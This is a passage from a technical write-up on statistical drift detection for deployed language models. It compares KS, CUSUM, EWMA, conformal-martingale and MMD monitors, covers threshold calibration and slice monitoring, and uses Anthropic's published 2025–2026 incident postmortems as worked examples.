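Case 3 has a contamination rate of 4 per cent. With 5,000 baseline values, the KS test needs about 1,510 responses to detect the change, while the mean test needs 68. With 500 baseline values, the KS statistic never reaches the critical value, while the mean test needs 77 responses.

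The size of the baseline also limits the mean test, but the test can still detect rare failures if they are severe enough. With 500 baseline values, the mean must move by at least $1.96/\sqrt{500} \approx 0.088$ standard deviations. Failures six standard deviations below average move it that far when they make up 1.5 per cent of responses.

Collecting more data in later windows cannot correct an unrepresentative baseline, because the detector compares every window with the same stored values. Response length takes little compute to measure, so an operator can store 50,000 values. Each judge score requires a call to another model, so the operator has to weigh the size of the baseline against its cost.

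### Leong's simulation of constant low-rate contamination

Leong tested the effect of mixing a constant share of unusual prompts into a safety classifier's stream. Each stream had 5,000 scores, and the shifted share was set at one of eight levels between 4 and 30 per cent. Leong set the thresholds on 50 unchanged streams, aiming for a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, and ran 20 shifted streams at each level. In the separate 800-run comparison of KS delays, every prompt after the change came from the shifted set.

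The table gives the lowest share that each detector found in at least 80 per cent of streams, and the delays in scores.

| Detector | Lowest share detected | Delay at that share | Delay at 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| KS, window of 100 | 20% | 365 | 1,421 |
| CUSUM, $k = 0.5$ | 4% | 931 | 88 |
| EWMA, $r = 0.05$ | 4% | 917 | 97 |

At 12 per cent contamination, CUSUM detected the change in every stream, while KS detected it in 11 of 20 (55 per cent). The KS delay of 1,421 is probably an average over only the streams where it raised an alarm. If so, it understates how long KS usually takes to detect the change.

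The cap on the KS distance explains this result well. At 12 per cent contamination, the true distance is at most 0.12, but a window of 100 has a single-test critical value of at least 0.136, and repeated testing raises it. KS could therefore detect the change only when a window happened to contain an unusually large number of shifted scores.

KS had a similar limit in a test with measured scores, in which the shifted share of responses rose to its final level over 50 prompts. Leong set the KS threshold in three ways. Depending on the method, KS detected the shift in 33 to 57 per cent of streams when the final share was 15 per cent, 67 to 87 per cent when it was 20 per cent, and 93 to 100 per cent when it was 25 per cent.

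The main simulation has several weaknesses. Its shifted scores came from a normal distribution clipped so that values below 0 became 0 and values above 1 became 1. This distribution was fitted to one classifier's scores on one type of prompt, and real scores could have a different shape. Every detector started when the contamination did, so none had to run through a long normal period first. The original plan was for 500 unchanged streams and 100 shifted streams per level, and Leong describes the reduced experiment as exploratory. With 20 streams, an observed detection rate of 80 per cent is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 58 to 92 per cent.

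The false-alarm rates also differed. On unchanged streams kept for validation, they were 8 per cent for KS, 6 per cent for CUSUM and 4 per cent for EWMA. This difference cannot explain why KS did worse, since a detector that raises more false alarms should also detect more changes.

The experiment did not find the lowest share that CUSUM and EWMA can detect, because 4 per cent was the smallest it tested. Even that share may have been difficult for CUSUM. The classifier's normal scores have a standard deviation of 0.087 and cannot exceed 1, so no score can be more than about 11.5 standard deviations above average. At 4 per cent contamination, the mean therefore rises by at most 0.46 standard deviations. If Leong's allowance of 0.5 is also in standard deviations, as is usual, CUSUM's running sum would not have climbed steadily, and its alarms would have come from chance clusters of high scores.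 This would help to explain why tripling the contamination cut the delay to less than a tenth of its previous length.

### Following the mean, or remembering longer?

Either of two differences could explain CUSUM's advantage over the KS monitor. CUSUM tracks the mean, which has no upper limit, and it can accumulate evidence from more than the latest 100 scores. A detector with a longer memory might do better at low contamination whichever statistic it used.

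The EWMA results suggest that the length of a detector's memory matters less. With a weight of 0.05 on each new score, EWMA gives more than 99 per cent of its weight to the latest 100 scores. It uses slightly less history than the KS window, yet it detected changes about as quickly as CUSUM when they affected 4 or 12 per cent of responses.

A longer window alone would probably not let KS detect 4 per cent contamination. Even with 1,000 scores in the window and a fully known baseline, the critical value of a single test is 0.043, which is above the largest gap that 4 per cent contamination can produce. At 12 per cent contamination, a window of 1,000 would help a great deal.

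Neither argument is conclusive, because the detectors may also have had different amounts of baseline information. In another of Leong's comparisons, increasing the number of baseline scores for KS from 100 to 500 removed its apparent disadvantage against the betting test.

A clean experiment would use four detectors on the same streams:

| | Latest 100 scores only | Evidence accumulates |
|---|---|---|
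| Follows the mean | Sliding average | CUSUM |
| Compares distributions | Sliding KS | CUSUM on binned likelihood ratios |

All four detectors would use the same baseline sample and have the same measured false-alarm rate. If the sliding average detected 4 per cent contamination nearly as well as CUSUM, CUSUM's advantage over sliding KS would come from tracking the mean. If the sliding average did as badly as sliding KS while both accumulating detectors did well, the advantage would come from accumulating evidence over time. Measuring a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 unchanged streams, compared with the 50 in Leong's simulation. The detectors need only stored or simulated scores, so the test should be practical to run.

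### Anthropic's incidents of 2025 and 2026

Two of Anthropic's published postmortems describe faults that affected only part of its traffic. The first covers August and September 2025. On 5 August, according to Anthropic, a routing error began sending about 0.8 per cent of requests for its Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer inputs. A routine change to load balancing on 29 August increased the share, which reached 16 per cent in the worst hour on 31 August.

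A second bug began on 25 August and occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some users who wrote in English saw Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of a reply, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. A third bug, in a compiler, sometimes made the system drop the most probable token. The bugs overlapped in time and produced different symptoms on different platforms, so user reports did not point to any one cause.

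Anthropic writes that its evaluations did not capture the degradation users reported, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. It also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, and its privacy controls limited engineers' access to the problematic conversations. One of its remedies is to run quality evaluations continuously on production systems.

The second postmortem covers three product changes in March and April 2026. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code, its coding tool, from high to medium. Users could choose another setting, but most kept the default. From 26 March, a bug affected sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. The software was supposed to clear the model's earlier reasoning once, but cleared it again on every later turn, which made the model forgetful and repetitive. On 16 April, Anthropic added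 the prompt that limited the length of replies. Early reports were again hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and neither internal use nor evaluations reproduced the problems at first.

Neither postmortem names the statistical detectors that Anthropic was using. The incidents can therefore illustrate the arithmetic of faults that affect only some responses, but they are not evidence of how well any detector works.

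The first postmortem also does not report how much worse a misrouted response was. The table below assumes either a mild fall of one standard deviation on a judge's scale or a severe fall of six standard deviations, as in Case 3. It also assumes independent responses, normally distributed scores and a fully known baseline.

| Share affected | Fall in affected scores | Mean test | KS test |
|---|---|---|---|
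| 0.8% | 1 | 60,000 | 197,000 |
| 0.8% | 6 | 1,670 | 29,000 |
| 16% | 1 | 150 | 490 |
| 16% | 6 | 5 | 73 |

When the affected share rises from 0.8 to 16 per cent, a factor of 20, the number of responses needed for detection falls by a factor of about 400. At the peak, even a modest monitor on that model's traffic could have detected the mild fall within a few hundred responses.

The error's earlier phase, which lasted 24 days, would have been much harder to detect. If a judge scores 500 responses a day and 0.8 per cent of them fail severely, the mean test reaches its critical value in a little over three days and KS in 58. If the same share of responses had only a mild fall in score, the mean test would take 120 days. KS would also need more than 29,000 baseline scores to reliably detect such a small share. Daily testing would lengthen all these waits.

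Misrouted responses tended to cluster. Anthropic explains that its routing is "sticky", so once the wrong server has answered a request, it is likely to answer the follow-ups too. A sample of 1,670 responses would contain about 13 misrouted ones on average. If they came in runs of ten, the sample would contain at most one run about 60 per cent of the time, and a detector could then easily miss the fault. Sampling one response per conversation avoids most of this clustering.

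Clustering also concentrates the harm, so the share of requests affected is a poor estimate of the share of users affected. About 30 per cent of Claude Code users during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server.

The changes of 2026 posed different problems. The prompt that limited reply lengths applied to all Claude Code traffic on three models, so its contamination rate was 100 per cent, but its effect was small. One evaluation showed a drop of 3 per cent. If this meant that the success rate on users' tasks fell from 80 to 77 per cent, a test of the mean would need only about 680 outcomes, but it is difficult to know whether each task succeeded. The idle-session bug had a stronger effect on a narrower group of sessions.

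### Monitoring by slice

A *slice* is a subset of traffic that shares a property, such as server pool, session type or language. A change that affects a small share of all traffic may affect a large share of one slice, so monitoring each slice separately can make the change easier to detect.

Suppose a slice makes up a share $s$ of all responses, and a fault lowers its average by $d$ standard deviations and affects nothing else. The pooled mean moves by only $sd$, so a pooled monitor needs

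$$\left(\frac{1.96}{sd}\right)^2$$

responses. A monitor on the slice alone needs $(1.96/d)^2$ responses from that slice. To collect them, it must wait for

$$\frac1s\left(\frac{1.96}{d}\right)^2$$

responses overall, which is $s$ times the pooled requirement. The same ratio holds for KS with a large baseline. If idle sessions produce 5 per cent of responses and their scores fall by one standard deviation, the pooled mean test needs about 1,540 responses. A separate monitor needs four from idle sessions, and these arrive after about 80 responses overall.

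Monitoring a slice of traffic can help even if the fault affects only part of that slice. Suppose the long-context servers handle 4 per cent of a model's requests, and a fifth of those, or 0.8 per cent of the total, are misrouted. If the misrouted requests' scores show a mild fall of one standard deviation, the pooled mean test needs 60,000 responses to detect it. A monitor on the long-context servers alone needs about 96 of their responses, or about 2,400 responses overall. The operator would still have to check that the servers caused the fall, because misrouted requests are also shorter than the ones these servers usually handle, which could affect the scores.

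Slices can also make a signal easier to interpret. Thai characters are normal in a reply to a Thai prompt but not in a reply to an English one, so a flag for unexpected characters needs to account for the prompt's language.

*A Synthetic Benchmark to Explore Limitations of Localized Drift Detections* (2024) tested how pooling affects common drift detectors. It added noise to one subgroup of an artificial tabular dataset and varied the subgroup's size. The detectors found the drift when the subgroup covered a large fraction of the data, but missed it in many of the cases where the subgroup was smaller. The exact sizes may not carry over to language models, but pooling a small changed subgroup with unchanged data dilutes the change in any kind of data.

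Slicing leaves a smaller sample in each slice. If a fault affects all traffic equally, a slice with 5 per cent of responses takes 20 times as long to detect it as a pooled monitor does. The reduced default effort in Claude Code was a broad change of this kind, at least among users who kept the default. An operator should therefore keep the pooled monitor as well.

Splitting responses into slices also leaves each slice with a smaller baseline. If an operator divides 5,000 baseline scores equally among 20 slices, each has 250, and the KS test can no longer reliably detect a fault that affects less than 8.6 per cent of a slice's responses. Running more monitors also produces more false alarms. If 20 independent monitors each have a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the chance that at least one raises a false alarm is 64 per cent, so each needs a stricter threshold.

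The operator also has to decide which slices to monitor before knowing where the next fault will occur. *Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts* (2024) presents a method that automates part of this choice by searching the training data for combinations of attributes that occur often, such as a particular language and product. For each combination, the method tests whether performance differs between the current window and a reference window. It then lists the subgroups that changed and by how much. For a deployed language model, past requests could replace the training data, and a judge score could measure performance.

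A search for the affected slice of responses can use only attributes that the operator records. The operator could have isolated the March 2026 bug this way only if the software had logged how long each session had been idle. Fields such as server pool, software version, platform, session age and prompt language take little space to store with each score. An operator who has them can divide old scores by these fields when complaints arrive, even if nobody was monitoring that slice before.

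## Setting alarm thresholds when normal traffic varies

A test at the 5 per cent level raises a false alarm on one unchanged sample in 20, and an operator who repeats it on new samples takes that risk each time. After $r$ independent repeats, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.95^r,$$

which is 64 per cent for 20 repeats and 99 per cent for 100. If a monitor tests each day's responses once, it will more likely than not raise a false alarm within two weeks.

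### Repeated tests on overlapping windows

Successive tests on a sliding window are far from independent. When a window of 100 responses moves forward by one, 99 of its values stay the same, so a test that raised no alarm at one position will probably raise none at the next. For a test of the mean on normally distributed scores, 20 successive positions of this window produce at least one false alarm about 11 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for 20 separate samples.

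Overlapping windows reduce the false alarms per test but increase them per response, because a sliding window tests much more often. Over the next 1,000 responses it takes 1,000 new positions, and the chance of a false alarm rises to roughly 90 per cent. Eleven separate windows covering the same 1,100 responses would have a 43 per cent chance.

Li measured false alarms when monitoring the gap between a judge's scores and human grades of the same responses. A test of the mean at the 5 per cent level, repeated on a rolling window after every new score, raised a false alarm on 75 per cent of unchanged streams. When the judge changed, 16 of 60 alarms came before the change.

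The simplest correction divides the permitted error by the number of tests. For 1,000 tests and a total error of 5 per cent, each test gets a level of 0.005 per cent, and its critical value rises from 1.96 to about 4.06 standard deviations. This is valid but stricter than necessary, because it ignores the overlap between windows. A sliding window of 100 needs a critical value of only about 3.5 to keep the error at 5 per cent over the same 1,000 tests. With the stricter value, a window has to be about a third longer to detect the same shift.

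### Calibration by simulation

The operator can instead measure how large the statistic gets when nothing has changed. To do this, the operator runs the detector on many streams of normal responses, using the same window, baseline size and start-up period as in production, and records the statistic's largest value in each stream. Each stream should be as long as the period that the false-alarm rate covers. A threshold at the 95th percentile of these maxima would have raised an alarm on about 5 per cent of the streams. The method works for any statistic and accounts for the overlap automatically.

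A longer stream gives the statistic more chances to reach a high value, so thresholds set from longer streams tend to be higher. Leong set one KS threshold from 30 unchanged streams of 500 scores and another from 30 of 800. When contamination rose to 15 per cent, the threshold from the shorter streams detected it in 57 per cent of cases and the one from the longer streams in 37 per cent. But if the lower threshold gives false alarms on 5 per cent of streams of 500 responses, it gives them on about 40 per cent of streams of 5,000.

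Leong's main experiment set each threshold at the 97th percentile of only 50 maxima. That percentile lies between the second- and third-largest values, so two or three unusual streams determine the threshold. In nine out of ten such calibrations, the true false-alarm rate on new streams would be between about 1 and 11 per cent. With 1,000 streams, the range would narrow to between about 2 and 4 per cent.

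This error could explain why the measured false-alarm rates differed almost fivefold between classifiers, a possibility Leong raises but did not test. The spread of each classifier's scores on normal traffic does not explain the difference, since DeBERTa had the highest rate although its scores varied little, and Llama Guard 3 had the second-lowest although its scores varied widely.

Checking a finished threshold also takes many streams. If $n$ new unchanged streams produce no alarm, Şenol points out, the true rate could still be as high as

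$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

at 95 per cent confidence. That is 22 per cent for 12 silent streams, and it takes 59 to bring the limit below 5 per cent.

Simulating more streams does not compensate for a poor sample of normal behaviour. An operator who draws 1,000 streams at random from 500 stored scores is only reusing those 500 scores. The simulated streams lack the structure of conversations, the changes in traffic at night and on weekends, and any type of request missing from the sample. Consecutive blocks cut from a long record include all of these, but 1,000 separate blocks of 5,000 responses require five million responses. Collecting that many measurements is realistic for response length but rarely for judge scores.

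### Anytime-valid monitoring

A threshold set by simulation is valid only for the stream length simulated. Anytime-valid methods limit the chance of *ever* raising a false alarm, no matter how long monitoring lasts or how often the operator checks the result.

The basic tool is a test martingale. This is a number $M_t$ that starts at 1, never becomes negative and, while nothing has changed, has an expected next value equal to its current one:

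$$\mathbb{E}[M_t \mid \text{past}] = M_{t-1}.$$

The wealth in the betting test on the mean is an example. In 1939 Jean Ville proved that

$$P\!\left(M_t \ge \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\ \text{for some } t\right) \le \alpha.$$

To see why an alarm threshold limits false alarms, suppose a gambler starts with 1 unit of money, plays only fair games and stops on reaching 20 units. No betting strategy can raise the average outcome of fair games, so the gambler's average final wealth is at most 1. The chance of reaching 20 is therefore at most 1 in 20, because a higher chance would push the average above 1. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026), which describes a software package for such tests, gives the example of a threshold of 100, which limits the chance of a false alarm to 1 per cent for the life of the stream.

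An e-process is a more general tool with the same guarantee. Its expected value is at most 1 under every behaviour that counts as normal, whenever the operator chooses to stop, so "normal" can be a range. For instance, Li's monitor of response quality tests whether the average score has fallen more than 0.05 below its baseline on a scale from 0 to 1.

For these guarantees to hold, the betting test requires the signal's expected value to equal the known baseline mean, whatever came before. The scores need not be normally distributed or have constant variance.

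That baseline mean is hard to obtain. Leong simulated the betting test on unchanged streams of 500 scores for each of his four classifiers. The false-alarm rate ranged from 0.0 to 0.8 per cent with the true mean, from 1.0 to 4.5 per cent with a mean estimated from 500 scores, and from 0.2 to 2.2 per cent with one estimated from 2,000.

Longer streams make this problem worse. The typical error of a mean estimated from 500 scores is about 0.045 standard deviations. With a well-chosen bet, an error of that size in the bettor's favour increases the logarithm of wealth by about 0.001 per response. The wealth would then reach 20 after about 3,000 responses, even though the true mean had not changed. The tolerance of 0.05 in Li's monitor allows for errors of this kind, but it also makes the monitor ignore real drops smaller than the tolerance.

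To detect changes in the judge, Li avoids the problem of varying traffic by re-scoring a fixed set of responses whose baseline mean is known exactly. An e-process on these scores detected a slightly more lenient judge in all 60 runs. A Page–Hinkley test with a calibrated threshold also kept its false alarms within the limit, but it detected the same change only 8 per cent of the time and needed extra unchanged streams for calibration. This comparison covers only one small change, so it does not establish which method is better in general.

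### Anytime-valid tests on a whole distribution

A test martingale can just as well follow the whole distribution. A conformal test martingale replaces each value with its rank among all the values so far. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, define the rank of the newest value $X_n$ as

$$p_n = \frac{\#\{i : X_i < X_n\} + \lambda_n\,\#\{i : X_i = X_n\}}{n},$$

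where $\lambda_n$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If behaviour has not changed, these ranks are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the shape of the signal's distribution. The detector bets that they will stop being even.

One such bet multiplies wealth by $0.3\,p^{-0.7}$. A score in the middle of the range, with $p = 0.5$, multiplies wealth by 0.49, and a very low score, with $p = 0.01$, multiplies it by 7.5. When ranks are evenly spread, the average factor is exactly 1, so the bet is fair.

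The choice of bet determines which changes the test detects quickly. The bet above gains from low scores. If the rank were small for both very high and very low scores, the bet would also gain from the wider spread in Case 2. The strength of the bet also matters. In Case 3, where 4 per cent of scores collapse, assume that the detector ranks each score against a stored baseline of 5,000. The bet $0.3\,p^{-0.7}$ then loses more on the 96 per cent of normal scores than it gains on the failures, so wealth shrinks in the long run. The gentler bet $0.7\,p^{-0.3}$ gains on balance and reaches a wealth of 20 after about 66 responses. An operator can average several fair bets instead of picking one in advance, because the average is also fair. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas combine bets in this way.

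A conformal test assumes that the responses are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering is equally likely. Xie considers this hard to justify for deployed language models. Users adapt their next request to the last reply, tools feed their results back into the model, and the documents the system retrieves change over time. The test's guarantee holds for any shape of distribution, but not under this kind of dependence.

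Limiting the probability of ever raising a false alarm also differs from guaranteeing a long average run length. As Bhattacharyya and Ramdas explain, a detector with a finite average run length eventually raises a false alarm on every unchanged stream, and it can have a high chance of doing so early if the remaining streams run long enough to keep the average high. For their own detectors, a guaranteed average run length of $\gamma$ also limits the chance of a false alarm within the first $m$ responses to at most $m/\gamma$. A run length of 100,000 therefore limits that chance to 5 per cent over the first 5,000 responses.

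### Late changes and Leong's scan martingale

A single martingale detects late changes slowly because its wealth usually shrinks while behaviour is normal. With the bet $0.3\,p^{-0.7}$, the logarithm of wealth falls by about 0.5 per response, so after 1,000 normal responses it is near −500. Evidence collected after a change must first make up this loss. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas show that the delay of the standard conformal test can grow in proportion to the number of responses before the change.

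One solution is to start a new martingale at every response and give each a share of the permitted error. The guarantee still covers the entire stream if the shares add up to no more than the total permitted error. In one simulation, the mean of a normally distributed signal rose by 1.2 standard deviations, and the restarted version detected the changes that came latest in the stream about 350 times as fast as the standard version.

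Martingales started later get smaller shares of the allowed error and so need more evidence, but the extra delay is modest. With the shares from that simulation and a total error of 5 per cent, a martingale started at response 10,000 must reach a log-wealth of about 15.5 instead of 3. An ideal bet on a shift of one standard deviation adds 0.5 to log-wealth per response, so this takes about 31 responses instead of 6. The method's theory assumes independent observations, and its proof that no detector can be faster applies only in the limit of late changes or long run lengths.

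Leong used a simpler version, the scan martingale. It ranks each score against 500 stored baseline scores and keeps 50 martingales running, starting a new one at every response and dropping the oldest. It raises an alarm when any of them reaches 1,000, which is 50 divided by 0.05. Leong used the same settings for all four classifiers. On 200 unchanged streams per classifier, the scan martingale's false-alarm rate was 0.0 to 1.0 per cent, compared with 2.0 to 9.5 per cent for the calibrated KS monitor.

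These low rates are not guaranteed for long streams. Each martingale has at most a 1-in-1,000 chance of ever reaching the threshold, so the chance that any of 50 martingales reaches it is at most 5 per cent. A stream of 500 responses starts about 500 martingales, which raises that limit to 50 per cent, and beyond 1,000 responses this argument gives no limit. Leong suggests either dividing the allowed error among the starts or setting the threshold by simulating streams of the intended length.

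Another gap in the argument is that all the ranks use the same stored baseline. If those 500 scores happen to be a little low, every later score will tend to rank too high. Each rank is fair when averaged over all possible baselines, but Ville's inequality requires it to be fair given what has already happened. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* attaches the same condition to its restarted test.

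The comparison with KS is also biased towards the scan martingale. Leong drew the scan martingale's unchanged streams from the same 500 scores that served as its baseline, so the baseline matched their distribution exactly and no score could fall outside its range. The KS monitor was tested on prompts from a separate collection.

The scan martingale probably raises fewer false alarms partly because it is less sensitive. When shifted prompts rose to 20 per cent of traffic, it detected the change in 13 per cent of streams for Llama Guard 3 and 30 per cent for ShieldGemma, while KS detected it in 97 and 100 per cent. For DeBERTa, which method performed better depended on the source of the shifted scores. Leong claims only that the scan martingale avoids the need to tune a threshold for each classifier, not that it detects shifts better.

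### Harmless variety in the requests

Real traffic includes coding questions, stories and long conversations, and a safety classifier scores each kind slightly differently even when all of it is harmless. Leong collected 3,768 harmless prompts from five sources to measure this effect on DeBERTa's scores. About half came from the dataset that supplied the original baseline, a quarter from general chat, and the rest from multi-turn conversations, creative writing and code.

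The KS monitor's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3 per cent on the original traffic to 23.4 per cent on the mixture, then fell to 2.6 per cent after Leong recalibrated the threshold on representative mixed traffic. He identifies creative writing as the main cause of the rise. He had removed the 62 per cent of creative prompts that DeBERTa scored as unsafe, but the rest still had a recognisably different distribution. Unfiltered traffic could cause even more false alarms, because the prompts he removed were harmless and had the highest scores.

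A mean-shift detector such as CUSUM ignores differences that leave the average unchanged, but the evidence does not settle whether this makes it safer. In the run that supplied the KS figures, CUSUM's false-alarm rate on the mixture reached 100 per cent. In another run of nominally the same experiment, it rose only from 6.1 to 6.6 per cent. Leong did not reconcile the two results and does not claim that CUSUM is robust.

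If the mixture raises the average score by less than CUSUM's allowance, the running sum keeps falling back to zero and the detector behaves much as before. If it raises the average by more, the sum climbs steadily and every sufficiently long stream triggers an alarm. DeBERTa's normal scores have a standard deviation of 0.087, so the usual allowance of half a standard deviation is only about 0.04 on the classifier's scale from 0 to 1.

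Calibrating on mixed traffic prevents false alarms caused by normal variation only while the mix of requests stays similar. It can also make the detector less sensitive, because a threshold high enough to avoid those alarms also causes the detector to miss real changes of the same size. Using a separate baseline for each type of request avoids some of this loss when every type has enough responses.

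### Thresholds that do not transfer between models

A threshold developed on one model can fail on another. In Şenol's study of long conversations, models answered questions about a changing state, such as a budget or the stock in several warehouses, over 100 turns. Şenol developed detection rules on GPT-4o-mini, but they failed his validation when he applied them unchanged to Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B.

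CUSUM on answer accuracy missed most of the planned changes in difficulty. A threshold on logical coherence, which scores whether successive reasoning steps contradict each other, signalled in 11 of 18 changed conversations for Llama-3 and 16 of 18 for Gemma 3. But it also signalled in conversations whose difficulty never changed, 6 of 12 for Llama-3 and 3 of 12 for Gemma 3. Şenol later tried a CUSUM with a different baseline. Its thresholds gave no false alarms in 12 unchanged conversations for GPT-4o-mini, but the same thresholds gave 3 in 12 for Llama-3.

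Some of these conversations were also a poor baseline for normal behaviour. When the models saw their full conversation history, accuracy fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 within 20 turns, even when the questions stayed easy. For most settings, no accuracy threshold kept false alarms at 5 per cent, because accuracy was falling even in the streams that were supposed to be unchanged. Before using calibration streams, an operator should plot the average signal over their length. If the average rises or falls, the detector needs a separate baseline for each stage of a conversation.

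Some of the test streams should contain an artificial change. Otherwise a detector that never raises alarms, like Şenol's ADWIN without its variance term, gets a perfect score on the false-alarm check. In a test with shifts introduced at turn 31, his original CUSUM monitor had caught none of them by turn 33, because its start-up period had not ended. A version without the start-up period caught 45 per cent of shifts of 0.3 and nearly all shifts of 0.5.

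### Sessions and daily cycles

Responses from the same session resemble one another. They share a user, a topic and often a server, so ten responses from one conversation contain less information than ten from separate ones. If every session contributes $m$ responses and any two of them have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the average is larger than for independent responses by a factor of

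$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

With ten responses per session and a correlation of 0.3 between responses in the same session, the variance of the sample mean is 3.7 times what it would be if all responses were independent. A sample of 1,000 responses then estimates the mean only as precisely as about 270 independent ones, and a test that assumes independence and is set to a 5 per cent false-alarm rate raises false alarms 31 per cent of the time.

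The betting test is also vulnerable to dependence between responses. If one refusal in a session makes another more likely, the expected value of the next flag depends on the previous one and no longer equals the baseline mean. A bettor who learns from recent responses can profit from this pattern even though the overall refusal rate has not changed.

Leong recommends sampling across independent sessions, but warns that this may reduce the dependence between responses without making the stream exchangeable. Taking one response from each session of ten discards data, but if responses within a session have a correlation of 0.3, the other nine add less information than nine independent responses would. An operator who wants to keep them all can calibrate the threshold on simulated streams made of whole sessions, so that the simulated maxima reflect the clustering within sessions.

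Daily cycles, such as the swings in output length on Alibaba's service, affect many responses in a row. Suppose a judge's average score swings 0.3 standard deviations above and below its daily mean, and the product serves 10,000 responses a day. The sum in the CUSUM tuned to Case 1, with an allowance of 0.15 and a limit near 29, would exceed 300 during the low part of each day. The CUSUM would raise an alarm daily even though every day is the same.

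The operator can deal with a cycle in several ways:

- Compare only complete days or weeks. The swings then cancel, but an alarm can come no sooner than the end of the period.
- Subtract the average for that hour of the week before monitoring the signal. This removes a regular swing in the mean, but not a regular change in spread, which a distribution-shift detector would still pick up.
- Keep a separate baseline for every hour of the week. This handles both, but dividing 5,000 baseline scores among 168 hours leaves about 30 for each, too few for a KS comparison of the tails.

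Whichever option the operator chooses, the calibration streams should cover whole weeks in their original order. Otherwise the threshold will not reflect the cycle that remains in the signal.

### A frozen or a rolling baseline

Normal traffic also changes permanently, as new customers arrive and people find new uses for a product. With a frozen baseline, the detector compares every window with the same approved period, so each lasting but harmless change eventually causes an alarm that does not go away. A rolling baseline continually replaces old responses with recent ones, so these alarms stop once it has caught up. However, *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) found in simulations of interacting agents that limits that adapt to recent behaviour can miss harmful change if it is slow enough.

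Suppose a single signal, quality, falls steadily by one standard deviation over 100,000 responses. Against a frozen baseline, the drop reaches 0.3 standard deviations, the size of Case 1, after 30,000 responses and keeps growing. A rolling baseline of the 5,000 responses before the current window falls along with quality. The difference between a window of 100 responses and that baseline stays at about 0.026 standard deviations throughout the decline. A single test of the mean needs a difference of about 0.2, so a monitor using the rolling baseline would raise only chance alarms.

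Leong recommends a rolling reference for long deployments where harmless drift is likely, but did not compare it with a frozen reference on gradual drift. The advice makes sense for detecting sudden faults in changing traffic, but a rolling reference alone does not protect against slow decline.

*WATCH* (2025) describes a compromise based on conformal test martingales. It reweights the stored values so that the comparison can adapt to mild shifts in the mix of inputs, and it raises an alarm when the shift is severe. This could prevent many alarms about harmless variation. However, a mild shift can still leave users worse off, so the operator can't judge harm by the size of the shift.

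Keeping both baselines usually takes little extra computation, since both comparisons use the same scores. The rolling comparison detects sudden changes, and the frozen one shows how far behaviour has moved from what the operator approved. Running both gives more chances for a false alarm, so each needs a stricter threshold than it would alone.

Xie notes that after a confirmed change, the operator may have to suspend the old calibration and rebuild it for the new conditions. Someone should first check a sample of the new responses, because a baseline collected during an undiscovered fault makes the fault look normal. The operator should also keep the original baseline and compare each replacement with it, because small drops can add up. Ten updates that each accept a drop of 0.1 standard deviations lower the baseline by a full standard deviation.

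## Choosing the signal so that a change moves its average

In Case 2 the scores spread out around an unchanged average, so a mean chart of the scores detects the change poorly. A chart of the squared scores detects it quickly, because their average rises from 1 to 2.25. Both charts can use the same CUSUM. By transforming the signal first, an operator can use a mean-shift detector to find changes in spread or in the tails.

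### Every difference is a difference in some average

If two distributions differ, some function of the signal has a different average under each. When the signal is a single number, this function can be a flag that equals 1 if the value is $x$ or less and 0 otherwise. The flag's average is the height of the cumulative distribution curve at $x$. Different distributions have different curves, so the average differs for at least one choice of $x$.

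MMD looks for the function with the largest difference. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test for Functional Data* (2020) gives the definition

$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q) = \sup_{\|f\|\le 1}\left|\mathbb{E}_P f - \mathbb{E}_Q f\right|,$$

where the kernel determines which functions $f$ are in the class and the limit on $\|f\|$ stops them from growing without bound. The result is the same as that of the formula based on average similarities. The function with the largest difference is called the *witness function*. Up to a scale factor, its value at $x$ is the average similarity of $x$ to recent items minus its average similarity to baseline items.

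For Case 2, with a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1, this is

$$w(x) = 0.555\,e^{-x^2/6.5} - 0.707\,e^{-x^2/4}.$$

It is negative for scores within about 1.6 of zero and positive further out. Near the middle it behaves much like the squared score, even though no one configured the detector to test for a change in spread. For very extreme scores it falls back towards zero, whereas the square keeps growing.

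MMD has limited sensitivity to rare failures. *Localizing Global Discrepancies* (2026) notes that the squared MMD shrinks with the square of the contamination rate, while the witness function shrinks only in proportion to it. In Case 3 the squared MMD is about 0.0018, roughly a ninth of the 0.017 in Case 1, although the mean falls almost as much.

A distribution-shift detector considers many functions, whereas a mean-shift detector considers one. The additional functions let the distribution-shift detector find changes that nobody anticipated, but they also give it more ways to find a difference by chance, so it usually needs more data.

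For one fixed function with standard deviation $\sigma_f$ on the baseline, the test of the mean reaches its critical value at about

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\,\sigma_f}{\mathbb{E}_1 f - \mathbb{E}_0 f}\right)^2$$

responses, where $\mathbb{E}_0$ and $\mathbb{E}_1$ are the averages before and after the change. *Classification Logit Two-sample Testing by Neural Networks* (2019) likewise explains that the power of such a test depends on the gap between the averages relative to the noise. A useful transformation makes that gap large compared with $\sigma_f$.

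### Squared scores and counts of extreme scores

Each transformation makes some of the four cases easier to detect than others.

| Average of | Baseline | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | −0.30 | 0 | −0.24 | 0 |
| Squared score | 1 | 1.09 | 2.25 | 2.44 | 2.50 |
| Flag for a score below −4 | 0.003% | 0.011% | 0.38% | 3.9% | 3.9% |

On a normal baseline, the squared score has a standard deviation of about 1.41. The rise of 1.25 in Case 2 is therefore 0.88 standard deviations, almost three times the shift in Case 1. At the 5 per cent level, an exact one-sided test on the sum of squares detects Case 2 more than half the time with seven responses and 80 per cent of the time with 18. The KS test needs about 197 responses to reach its critical value.

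The likelihood ratio leads to the same transformation. For a normal signal whose standard deviation rises from 1 to 1.5,

$$\log\frac{f_1(z)}{f_0(z)} \approx 0.278\,(z^2 - 1.46),$$

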